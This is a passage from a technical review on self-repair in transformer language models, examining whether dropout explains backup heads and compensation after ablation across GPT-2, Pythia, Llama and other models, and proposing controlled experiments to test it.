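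They also examined two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch. Ablating the suppressing heads in the finished models lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51, within or close to the range for Pythia. On this measure, suppression is not obviously weaker without dropout.

These heads differ from GPT-2 small's head 10.7, which lowers the logit of the right name and so contributes to self-repair on the name task. The Pythia heads lower the logit of the wrong name and help the model once they have developed. Dahiya and Blondin did not measure self-repair, but their result bears on where suppression comes from. In Pythia, suppression develops after the copying heads have begun to cause errors, and it corrects those errors, which is enough to explain why training produces it.

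### Co-ablation in eight other models

In each of eight models outside the GPT-2 family, Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten other heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. They divided the resulting damage to the model's predictions on repeated random tokens by the damage from ablating the same four heads and ten random ones. A result of 1 means the ten chosen heads mattered no more than random heads.

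For comparison, they also chose ten heads by ordinary ablation in the intact model, and ten by taking the next-strongest induction heads.

| Model | Dropout in pretraining | Conditional co-ablation | Ordinary ablation | Next induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 0 | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0 | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
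| Gemma-2-2B | Probably 0 | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probably 0 | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Probably 0 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probably 0 | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

The entries marked "probably" are based on a general statement by Liu and colleagues that developers of large language models don't use dropout, not on a check of these four models.

In GPT-Neo, ordinary ablation found heads that did nearly twice as much damage as the ones conditional co-ablation found. Ordinary ablation cannot detect a dormant backup, so the heads that mattered most in GPT-Neo were probably already active in the intact model and sharing the work. This does not establish that models need dropout to develop dormant backups, because Qwen2.5 probably had no dropout either and shows the opposite pattern, with 22.46 for conditional co-ablation against 3.15 for ordinary ablation. Even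 in Qwen2.5 the heads were not completely hidden, since a method that estimates each head's importance from gradients in the intact model did almost as well, at 22.36.

The table shows how much models trained without dropout differ from one another. It has no row for a model trained with dropout, so it cannot show whether dropout matters.

### What else differs between the families

Dropout is one of several differences between GPT-2 and the models it has been compared with.

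| | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | Pythia | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | None reported |
| Attention and MLP layers | In sequence | In sequence | In parallel | In sequence |
| Input and output embeddings | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Training text | Web pages | The Pile | The Pile | Mixed public sources |
| Final normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |

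**Parallel layers.** In GPT-2, the input to each MLP layer includes the output of the attention layer before it. In Pythia, the two layers receive the same input, so an MLP layer can't respond to the heads beside it. In models with the same number of layers, a head therefore has one more MLP layer after it in GPT-2 than in Pythia. A head in the last layer has one in GPT-2 and none in Pythia, where only the final normalisation can compensate for its loss. This would make GPT-2 look better at self-repair at every depth, with the largest difference in the late layers, where most of the repair happens.

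GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. A token's own vector therefore tends to raise that token's logit, which pushes the model to repeat the current token. McDougall and colleagues speculate that negative heads might form partly to counteract this tendency. More suppression means more negative feedback, which increases measured self-repair. They add that shared embeddings can't fully explain negative heads, because models with separate embeddings also have them.

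Rushing and Nanda tested the models on The Pile, which was used to train Pythia but not GPT-2. GPT-2 will predict some of this text badly, and this changes which tokens are in a head's top 2% and how large the direct effects are. It isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the measured repair.

**Size.** A larger model has more components that could compensate for a removed one. Size is the easiest difference to control because two pairs of models nearly match. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 144 heads, and GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M both have 384. Giving GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, a separate output matrix (50,257 tokens by 768 numbers) would add 39 million and close nearly all of its gap to Pythia-160M. The models in each pair still differ in layer arrangement, embeddings and training text.

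The final normalisation restores part of a lost logit by scaling up what remains in the stream, and it restores more when the logits are large. A model with larger logits would therefore show more self-repair, regardless of its dropout rate.

Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation throughout, so the choice of ablation can't explain differences within their study. It does affect comparisons between studies, since the GPT-2 backup heads were found with mean and zero ablation, and Gong and colleagues used zero ablation on their eight models. Its effect also varies within a single model. In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation changed the final scaling much more than other kinds of ablation for one head in the last layer, but by about the same amount for another.

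GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in only two of the features in the table, dropout and training text, so it is the best natural comparison. Rushing and Nanda didn't include it. The only evidence on GPT-Neo is Conmy's comment and one row of Gong and colleagues' results, both about induction heads.

### How large a difference would count

Any difference between GPT-2 and the other models has to be compared with the large differences among models without dropout. In the co-ablation results, the value for Qwen2.5 is twelve times that for Pythia-160M. Ahmad and colleagues found similar variation on their true-or-false task, where they followed one opposing neuron in each of four models as they weakened and then reversed the signal. The neuron's contribution to the verdict rose from −0.10 to +0.25 in Llama 3 and from −5.7 to +8.7 in Qwen2.5, although Qwen2.5's verdicts were only 2.4 times as strong overall.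 The researchers picked these single neurons as examples, so the contrast is illustrative.

If dropout made self-repair several times stronger, the GPT-2 curves would probably stand apart in Rushing and Nanda's plot of all seven models. Rushing and Nanda don't mention such a gap, though they weren't looking for one. An increase of a quarter or a half couldn't be detected in these data, and it couldn't be attributed to dropout either, because GPT-2's extra MLP layer and shared embeddings could also strengthen self-repair.

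The comparison is much more informative about whether dropout is necessary for self-repair. Later components also make up for lost ones in Pythia and Llama-7B, as they do in Chinchilla. Someone who still holds that self-repair requires dropout would need to explain each of these cases separately.

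## Experiments in which only dropout is varied

Isolating the effect of dropout requires training the same network on the same data with and without it. Researchers have done this many times with image classifiers, translation models and language models, and in several of these experiments they also removed parts of the trained networks. However, no published study appears to have measured self-repair in models that differ only in dropout. Most of the removal experiments measured the total effect, which is how much accuracy the network loses. A small loss can mean either that other parts compensated or that the removed part contributed little in the first place.

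### Removing units from image classifiers

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on MNIST digits at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks had the correct labels and others had randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. After training, they set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

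Both groups lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Past that point, the accuracy of the memorising networks fell quickly. The networks trained on correct labels lost much less accuracy, and the choice among the three dropout rates made little difference to them.

Morcos and colleagues had expected dropout to protect a network against ablation only up to about the dropout rate used in training. A network can guard against dropout by storing the same information in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. As a rough model, suppose each piece of information is stored in k units and the experimenter ablates a random fraction q of all units. A piece is lost only if all its copies are ablated, which has a probability of about qᵏ. With two copies, the network loses 1% of its information at q = 0.1 but 25% at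 q = 0.5. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, a third copy would reduce the information lost from 1% to 0.1%, so training would do little to encourage one.

If the copies are always active, they are sharing the load, and ablating one would show no self-repair. The experiment also had no networks trained without dropout, so it can't show how much protection dropout adds.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained a baseline AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, to recognise 365 kinds of scene. In a second version, they also dropped half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer at random during training. They then ablated each unit in turn and recorded the fall in accuracy for the kind of scene that suffered most.

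In the baseline, removing a single unit from the fifth layer lowered accuracy on some kind of scene by over 10% for more than half of the layer's units. Dropout made the largest fall much smaller for every unit in the layer, but lowered overall accuracy by about 2%. The falls became larger in the fourth layer, where the researchers had not added dropout. Dropout had spread information across the units of the fifth layer, while the fourth layer had become more dependent on single units. Something similar could happen in GPT-2, whose dropout acts on attention weights but never on individual MLP neurons.

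### Dropping whole layers

Structured dropout is a fairer test of the hypothesis than GPT-2's dropout, because it amounts to a series of ablations during training.

In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019), Fan, Grave and Joulin skipped each layer of a transformer with a probability of 0.2 during training, a technique they called LayerDrop. Their 16-layer language model, trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, reached a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 18.7 for the same architecture without LayerDrop. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) They also tuned the ordinary dropout rate, so LayerDrop may not be the only difference between the two models.

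When they deleted every other layer of the trained model, it still reached a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text, and further training improved this only to 20.56. Models trained without LayerDrop did badly after the same deletion. Deleting a run of consecutive layers harmed even the model trained with LayerDrop, especially when the run was the first or last half of the model.

LayerDrop improved predictions when the model saw a small collection of text many times. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in modern conditions, with a single pass over much more text. They did more than 2,400 training runs, with models of 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. The table gives the loss on new text when every layer has the same chance of being skipped.

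| Model size | No dropout | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 million | 2.294 | 2.331 | 2.369 |
| 503 million | 2.110 | 2.141 | 2.174 |
| 906 million | 1.953 | 1.977 | 2.008 |

Layer dropout made the predictions worse in every case, but less so in larger models. Elhoushi and colleagues reduced the damage further by skipping later layers more often than early ones and lowering the dropout rate to zero over the course of training. With an average rate of 5%, the largest of the three models then reached a loss of 1.951, about the same as without dropout.

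The loss jumped as soon as the researchers skipped layers in models trained without layer dropout, but it rose gradually in models trained with it.

They also tried to speed up text generation by having a subset of a model's layers draft the next tokens and the full model check them. For the 906-million-parameter model without dropout, the best subset they found took 66% of the full model's time, and the full model accepted 94% of its tokens. With a skipping rate that rose to 0.4 in the last layer, the best subset took 48% of the time, and the full model accepted 97% of its tokens.

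Most of this evidence does not distinguish repair from other kinds of robustness, and one result can't be repair. In a test called early exit, Elhoushi and colleagues stopped the computation partway through the model and read the prediction from the residual stream at that point. The models trained with layer dropout did better at every depth. No later layers remained to compensate, and the early layers computed exactly what they compute in the full model, so the gain must come from what those layers always write to the residual stream.

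Skipping a layer in the middle is a better test because the later layers can respond. But the researchers recorded only the loss, so we don't know whether the later layers changed their output or the skipped layer mattered less.

The robustness also depended on the kind of removal used in training. Dropping only alternate layers made the model most tolerant of skipped layers but did not improve early exit. Dropping later layers more often made early exit work well but left the model less tolerant of skipped layers. If this holds for milder kinds of dropout, the dropout in GPT-2 would mostly have taught it to tolerate small disturbances and occasionally not attending to a token, rather than the loss of a whole layer.

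Another result suggests that the effects of dropout can last after the rate is reduced. Models whose dropout rate fell to zero by the end of training did about as well in early exit as models with the same average rate held constant.

### Dropping whole heads

Whole attention heads are closer to the components examined in studies of self-repair. In *Scheduled DropHead*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) trained English-to-German translation models with 16 heads in each attention layer and dropped whole heads at a rate of 0.2. The rate was constant in one version, while in the other it started high, fell to zero and rose again.

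They then removed one head at a time from the trained models to find the most important head in each layer. The table gives the average drop in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, when that head is removed.

| Where the heads attend | No head dropout | Constant rate | Varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the English sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| From the German to the English | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
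| Within the German written so far | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Head dropout with a varying rate made the most important head matter 22% to 40% less. The reduction was smallest for attention within the German text, the type most similar to attention in a language model. The researchers concluded that the heads were sharing the work more evenly. This is plausible, but they didn't measure direct effects, so repair by later layers could account for part of the change.

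The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the models with head dropout also had a lower ordinary dropout rate, 0.2 instead of 0.3. The method also scales up the surviving heads according to how many it has dropped. If 4 of the 16 heads are missing, the other 12 count 1.33 times as much. This scaling makes up for some of the loss, so later layers may have less to learn about repairing it.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary dropout on the attention weights, the kind GPT-2 has. Its BLEU score was 28.7, the same as the baseline's, compared with 29.2 for constant head dropout. Their results for removing heads do not include this model, which would have been the most informative comparison for understanding GPT-2.

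### More copies and fewer features

A second group of experiments tests how dropout changes the features a network represents. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in an image. Dropout could lead a network to store more copies of each feature but fewer different features, because the number of neurons is limited. For example, a layer of 64 neurons can represent 64 features with one neuron each, but only 32 if each feature needs two neurons to survive dropout.

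Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel. Let C be the amount of information a layer could carry without noise, D the dropout rate and N the number of dropout layers the information passes through. Without any redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of what reaches it, so the amount that survives is about

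C(1 − D)ᴺ

With an error-correcting code, which stores information redundantly so that later layers can restore what is missing, the network can carry about

C(1 − D)

through all the layers. At a rate of 0.1 and a depth of twelve layers, this is the difference between 28% and 90% of the capacity. The advantage would be much smaller in a transformer, because dropout acts on what each layer adds to the residual stream and not on the stream itself.

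Marshall and Kirchner tested whether dropout makes a network's code more redundant by training image networks to reproduce their input at dropout rates from 0 to 80%. They measured how the variation in a layer's activations was spread across directions. If a few directions hold most of the variation, many neurons carry the same information. Higher dropout rates generally produced this concentrated pattern, which fits a more redundant code. Marshall and Kirchner did not identify the code itself.

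Self-repair depends heavily on the type of code. Suppose a layer holds three copies of a number and a later layer averages them. Zeroing one copy lowers the average by a third, so there is no repair. If the later layer takes the median instead, zeroing one copy doesn't change the result, so the error is corrected. Even this would not count as self-repair in a language model unless the lost copy had a direct effect on the logits.

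Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted the features. They trained small networks to decide whether groups of four bits contain an odd or even number of ones, with 16 to 128 hidden neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a longer list of features of which few are active at once. From each feature's share p of the total activation, they calculated the effective number of features:

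F = exp(−Σ p log p)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure therefore gives little weight to features that are rarely or weakly active.

Dropout steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%. The reduction was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones, as one would expect if copies of features had to fit in limited space. Bereska and colleagues propose that each feature takes up more neurons under dropout and that the network stops representing less essential features to make room.

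But they did not count the copies, and they describe the finding as exploratory. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so some of the missing features may be ones that a poorly trained network never learned. Either way, redundancy within a layer would count as shared load.

### Language models trained with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the one needed here. They pretrained BERT without dropout and at a rate of 0.1, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters without dropout and at 0.3, keeping the architecture and data the same within each comparison. The models with dropout had higher loss on new text. The Pythia models with dropout also judged grammaticality less accurately, and BERT with dropout did worse at answering questions after further training. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 reduced performance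 less than 0.3 did. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training still gave worse results than using none.

They then tested how easily they could change a fact in the BERT models. They shuffled the facts so that a subject was paired with the wrong object, taught the model the new pairing, and tested it on phrasings that they had kept out of the teaching. They used two methods:

- **MEND** trains a small extra network that turns the error on a new fact into a change in the model's weights.
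- **ReFT** leaves the weights alone and learns to adjust the model's internal representations at a few positions in the text.

With MEND, edits succeeded significantly more often in the models trained without dropout, across five random seeds. With ReFT there was no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit to the weights may miss some of them. They did not look for the copies. The models with dropout were also worse language models, which may have made them harder to edit even without extra copies.

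Even if the copies exist, they would produce self-repair only if some contributed more when another was missing. The editing experiment can't show whether this happens.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that dropout during post-training (the stage after pretraining) helped models of 135 million parameters retain more of their earlier abilities when they were later trained on something else. This is robustness to changed weights, which may have little to do with how a model responds to a missing head.

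### Measuring self-repair in matched models

A first test might need no new training. Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, and if the release includes the Pythia pairs, a researcher could ablate heads in both models of each pair and compare the repair. A difference would suggest that dropout affects self-repair, but the dropout rate of 0.3 is three times GPT-2's, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of dropout on attention weights from those of dropout elsewhere.

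A better test would be to train five versions of GPT-2 small from scratch: one without dropout, one with GPT-2's usual mixture, one with dropout only on the attention weights, one with dropout only on the layer outputs, and one with dropout of whole heads. The four versions with dropout would use a rate of 0.1, and each version would train for one pass over the same text. For each random seed, all five would start from identical weights and train on the text in the same order.

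Five seeds would mean 25 training runs. If dropout had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs of a given version showed more repair than all five runs without dropout. With three seeds the chance would be 1 in 20, so the equivalent result would be weak evidence because there are four such comparisons.

Dropout also changes how quickly a model learns. The *STLM Engineering Report* (2024) found that dropout made updates noisier throughout the training of small language models, especially early on. A model with dropout may therefore be less well trained after the same number of steps. Experiments should compare models with and without dropout twice, once after equal training and once using saved versions with equal loss on new text.

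**Total repair.** The researcher would measure the repair of single heads on ordinary text, as Rushing and Nanda did, and divide the summed self-repair by the summed direct effect. This would give a percentage without the extreme values that they got from single tokens. In the ablated runs, the normalisation factors should stay at their values from the intact model, so that rescaling doesn't count as repair. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small and found that the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so fixing the factors doesn't hide real backups.

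**Sources of repair.** With the normalisation fixed, self-repair is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later components. Each change can be split in two. If a component contributes x before the ablation and y after it, then

less opposition = min(y, 0) − min(x, 0)

more support = max(y, 0) − max(x, 0)

and the two parts add up to y − x. A head that goes from −0.5 to +0.2 supplies 0.5 by opposing less and 0.2 by supporting more. To count dormant backups, the researcher would include only the support from components whose x was close to zero, using a threshold chosen in advance.

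**Shared load.** This has to be measured in the intact model. If c is the contribution of each component that supports the right token, the effective number of supporters is

(Σc)² / Σc²

This number is 1 when one head contributes everything and 4 when four heads contribute equally. If dropout spreads a function over more components, the number should rise even if self-repair doesn't.

To check causation, the researcher would take the freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on the backup heads and apply it to every component whose contribution grows after an ablation. These components should be selected on one set of prompts and tested on another.

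The ablations are needed to find dormant backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Comparing only the intact models trained with and without dropout could therefore miss the backups that Wang and colleagues proposed dropout to explain.

The same measurements should be repeated on the name task. The name movers should be identified separately in each model, because training from a different starting point may put them in different heads.

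### What each claim predicts

The three claims about dropout make different predictions for these runs.

| Claim | Runs without dropout | Runs with dropout | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout is necessary for self-repair | No self-repair | Self-repair possible | Clear self-repair without dropout |
| Dropout is sufficient for self-repair | No prediction | Self-repair in every run | A run with dropout but no self-repair |
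| Dropout makes self-repair stronger | Some self-repair | More self-repair at equal loss | The same amount or less |

The first claim already fails in Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama-7B, so the new runs would mainly confirm that with a cleaner comparison. The second could hold even if dropout contributed nothing, because if every transformer of this size repairs itself, so does every transformer with dropout. A harder test would look for a form of repair that the runs without dropout lack, perhaps dormant backups on the name task or repair early in training.

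The experiment would be most useful for the third claim, but total self-repair could be a misleading measure, because dropout might strengthen backups and weaken negative feedback by similar amounts. The predictions below, which follow from the narrower version of the dropout argument, therefore treat each source of self-repair separately.

| Version | Shared load | Dormant backups | Negative feedback |
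|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs only | Little change | Little change | Slightly less |
| Attention weights only | More | More, for heads that read one token | Less |
| GPT-2's mixture | Similar to attention weights only | Similar to attention weights only | Less |
| Whole heads | More | More, for most heads | Less |

The whole-head version is the most favourable case for the hypothesis because it removes the same components that the experimenter later ablates. If it produced more shared load but no more dormant backups than the runs without dropout, even frequent removal of heads during training would not create backups at this scale, and the milder dropout in GPT-2 would be an unlikely cause. If it produced backups and the attention-weight version did not, random removal could create them, but GPT-2's dropout would probably be too weak to do so. The results would support the hypothesis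 most strongly if both versions had more dormant backups than the runs without dropout and those backups passed the causal check.

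## Sources of self-repair that do not need dropout

Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama-7B self-repair even though they were trained without dropout, so something else must be able to produce the effect. McGrath and colleagues proposed a cause that, like dropout, would teach a network during training to keep working when damaged. Most of the other candidate explanations treat self-repair as a side effect instead.

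### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggested that gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, even though components never fail in use. Training would then contain a kind of "natural dropout", and a network that tolerated the loss of a layer would do better. They call this conjecture and did not test it, and they don't say how a component would break. An update that lowers the loss on one batch of text might ruin a component needed for other text.

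Natural failures probably put much less pressure on the network to self-repair than dropout does. If a component contributes c to a prediction and fails on a fraction f of training steps, its failures add about f × c² to the average loss under squared error. This is 0.1c² at f = 0.1, which is roughly the rate at which dropout in GPT-2 disables a head that reads one token. At f = 0.001, it is a hundredth of that.

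Rare breaks would also be unlikely to preserve a backup. While a component is broken, training pushes the others to compensate. Once the component works again, a backup that has stopped contributing no longer helps reduce the loss, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, would tend to erode it. To preserve the backup, breaks would have to recur throughout training, as dropout does.

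The conjecture predicts that components will fail abruptly during training and then recover, and that self-repair will grow after the failures begin. It also predicts that, among models trained without dropout, less stable training settings, such as a higher learning rate, will lead to more self-repair.

EleutherAI has released Pythia checkpoints from many points in training, so a researcher could track each head's direct effect on a fixed set of prompts and look for sudden drops. This would miss any break that began and ended between two checkpoints. The researcher could also cause breaks by adding noise to the weights of a random head every few thousand steps in some models but not others. That would show whether breaks can produce self-repair, but not whether they happen in ordinary training.

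### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Normalisation can cause self-repair without any learned response to damage. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Rushing and Nanda worked out the size of this effect for a head with no later heads or MLP layers to respond to it:

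Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, logit is the correct token's original logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The second bracket is the logit that would remain if nothing responded, so the normalisation increases that logit by a percentage. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The ablation leaves 9.5, and the normalisation adds 2% of that, or 0.19. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which means the normalisation has repaired 38% of the head's direct effect. A 2% rescaling can repair this much because the direct effect is small compared with the whole logit. With a logit of 20, the same rescaling would repair 78%.

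Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream because components often write in similar directions. If the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 5, with a cosine of 0.4 between them, removing the output leaves a stream of length √(100² − 2 × 100 × 5 × 0.4 + 5²) = 98.1, so S/S′ is 1.019.

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and measured the change in the normalisation factor on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it. Pythia runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only the normalisation could have caused this.

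They summarise the effect as "around 30%", but they use the figure for two different quantities. In their results, it is the share of a head's direct effect that the normalisation restores, averaged over many layers. In their discussion, it is the maximum share of self-repair that the normalisation explains. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and total self-repair is 0.3, and the normalisation supplies 0.15 of that, it restores 30% of the direct effect but explains 50% of the self-repair.

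Ahmad and colleagues put the contribution of normalisation far lower. They studied how neurons respond when the signal behind a true-or-false verdict changes, and tested whether rescaling could explain the responses. In three models, they measured how much the size of the stream changed, which gave rescaling factors between 0.89 and 1.16. They then calculated how much such a factor could change the contribution of one prominent neuron in each model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the observed change, and in half of the cases they list, its effect was in the wrong direction. All three neurons also switched from opposition to support, which multiplying by a positive factor cannot cause.

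The two figures mostly measure different things. Rushing and Nanda measure the effect of rescaling on the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measure its effect on one neuron's contribution. In the example above, 2% of the remaining logit is 0.19, but 2% of a neuron's contribution of −0.1 is −0.002.

The interventions also differ. Deleting an output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced the signal with its opposite, which leaves something of similar size in place. At high strengths they inserted more than they had removed, so the norm can grow. They say their check does not carry over to deletion, so the 4.5% is not a correction of the 30%.

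A measurement on the name task falls between the two. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and split the repair exactly into its sources. With ten heads ablated, later parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that suppress the right name supplied 0.32 logits by suppressing it less, the remaining heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the normalisation supplied 0.14, or 14% of the repair. The normalisation's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it became slightly harmful once they had ablated more than about 140 heads. They measured the difference between two names' logits, about 4.6 in the intact model, so the normalisation had less to amplify than if they had measured a whole logit.

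### Opposition that is already there

Negative feedback also produces self-repair without any training for failure, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that it explains self-repair in general.

On their dose scale, λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is fully reversed. In each of four language models, they found a core of one or two neurons that carries between 53% and 57% of the true-or-false verdict. They set the core to a chosen dose and measured how much a later unit contributed. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement, in a model altered in the matching way, and recorded how far the verdict weakened. This contribution, E, includes the unit's effects through later components, so it is broader than a direct effect.

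The contributions followed a straight line:

E = own + γ × λ

The "own" term is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and the gain γ is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. One neuron in Llama 3 has an own term of −0.015 and a gain of −0.032.

| Dose λ | Contribution of the neuron | Effect on the original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.047 | Opposes it |
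| 0 (signal gone) | −0.015 | Opposes it about a third as much |
| −1 (signal reversed) | +0.017 | Supports it |

The intermediate dose shows that the neuron responds to the core in the same way throughout. With only the first and last rows, the neuron would appear to switch from opposing to helping.

Of the 81 units, 68 followed the law. Of those, 52 had negative gains and 16 were relays, which pass the signal on and weaken with it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. Beyond a full reversal, the responses flattened and only ten units stayed on their lines.

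Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output also tended to have larger gains. Because this alignment can be calculated without running the model, the correlation suggests that the gain is a fixed property of the network, present on every prompt.

A strictly dormant backup would stay inactive until the signal failed. A component that responds linearly to signal loss gives half its full response when half the signal is missing, and signals constantly vary in strength on ordinary text. Training could therefore shape the gain without any component ever failing. The four models were probably trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the source of these gains.

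A linear response does not rule out dropout as the explanation for GPT-2, however, because a backup that had learned to damp dropout noise would also have a constant negative gain.

For GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in which name plays which role, with name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads of the name circuit sit in later layers, where they can respond to the core. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative gains.

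| Head | Usual description | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Head 11.6 is not among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues originally listed. Head 10.7, which mainly performs copy suppression, accounts for 71% of the summed gains. Of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded, and 11.10 responded nonlinearly. When the researchers added 10.7 to the core, the response of 11.10 became linear too, so 11.10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

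The dose experiment could also miss some of the heads that respond to deletion. When Gong and colleagues zero-ablated all three name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled. Those eight include 10.1 and 10.6, which hardly responded to the swap. Gong and colleagues' total doesn't show how much these two added, but the swap is a milder intervention because Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 working, and because swapping one name for another preserves whatever the name movers write regardless of the name. A backup head that responds to this shared part would not react to the swap. Some backup heads must respond to something else, since Wang and colleagues saw backup heads respond to mean ablation, which also preserves much of the shared part.

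The evidence also doesn't yet support the general claim. Ahmad and colleagues tested the four newer models on one task, with one answer position, and picked units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". The ratio of 52 to 16 may be quite different for other units. The GPT-2 sample is ten heads, and the result is somewhat sensitive to the analysis. When they refitted the lines without the intact model's data, two of the reachable heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the core can't influence began to pass it.

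### Repair on the name task without dropout

Gupta and colleagues also studied the name task in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all six without dropout, on the same text in the same order. For a fair comparison, Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in each model and estimated what happens when the lost direct contribution is exactly 0.5 logits. The approximate results for the smallest and largest models were:

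| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker suppression | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Restored by other components and normalisation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fall in the logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model performed slightly better after the damage than before it. About two thirds of its repair came from attention heads that suppressed the correct name less than they had before.

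The rest of the repair is also relevant to dropout because it includes the response of ordinary attention heads. In a related test with a loss of about 0.8 logits, heads that were neither ablated nor suppressors recovered part of the loss that remained after suppression weakened, about 80% of it in Pythia-410M and 9% in Pythia-12B. This is the task on which Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so dropout is not necessary for later heads to compensate when others stop copying a name. However, the measurement is a net sum over many heads, so it doesn't show how many of them were inactive beforehand.

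Self-repair was also weaker in larger models, even though dropout was the same. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in the OPT family. Anyone comparing models of different sizes, such as GPT-2 small and Llama-7B, could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of dropout.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression exists to correct an overshoot. In the four smaller models, but not the two largest, predictions read after each layer favoured the right name more strongly partway through than at the end. Pythia-410M's suppressing heads took about 1.1 logits off the right name's lead over the repeated one, or 25% of the final logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits or 5% in Pythia-12B. In checkpoints saved during training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together, though Gupta and colleagues point out that this is only an association. If they are right,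 models learn suppression during training because it improves predictions on intact runs, and repair after an ablation is a by-product.

Training also seems to build and maintain opposition between adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it in the OLMo 7B language model after 5% of training. It had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers.

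### Iterative inference and superposition

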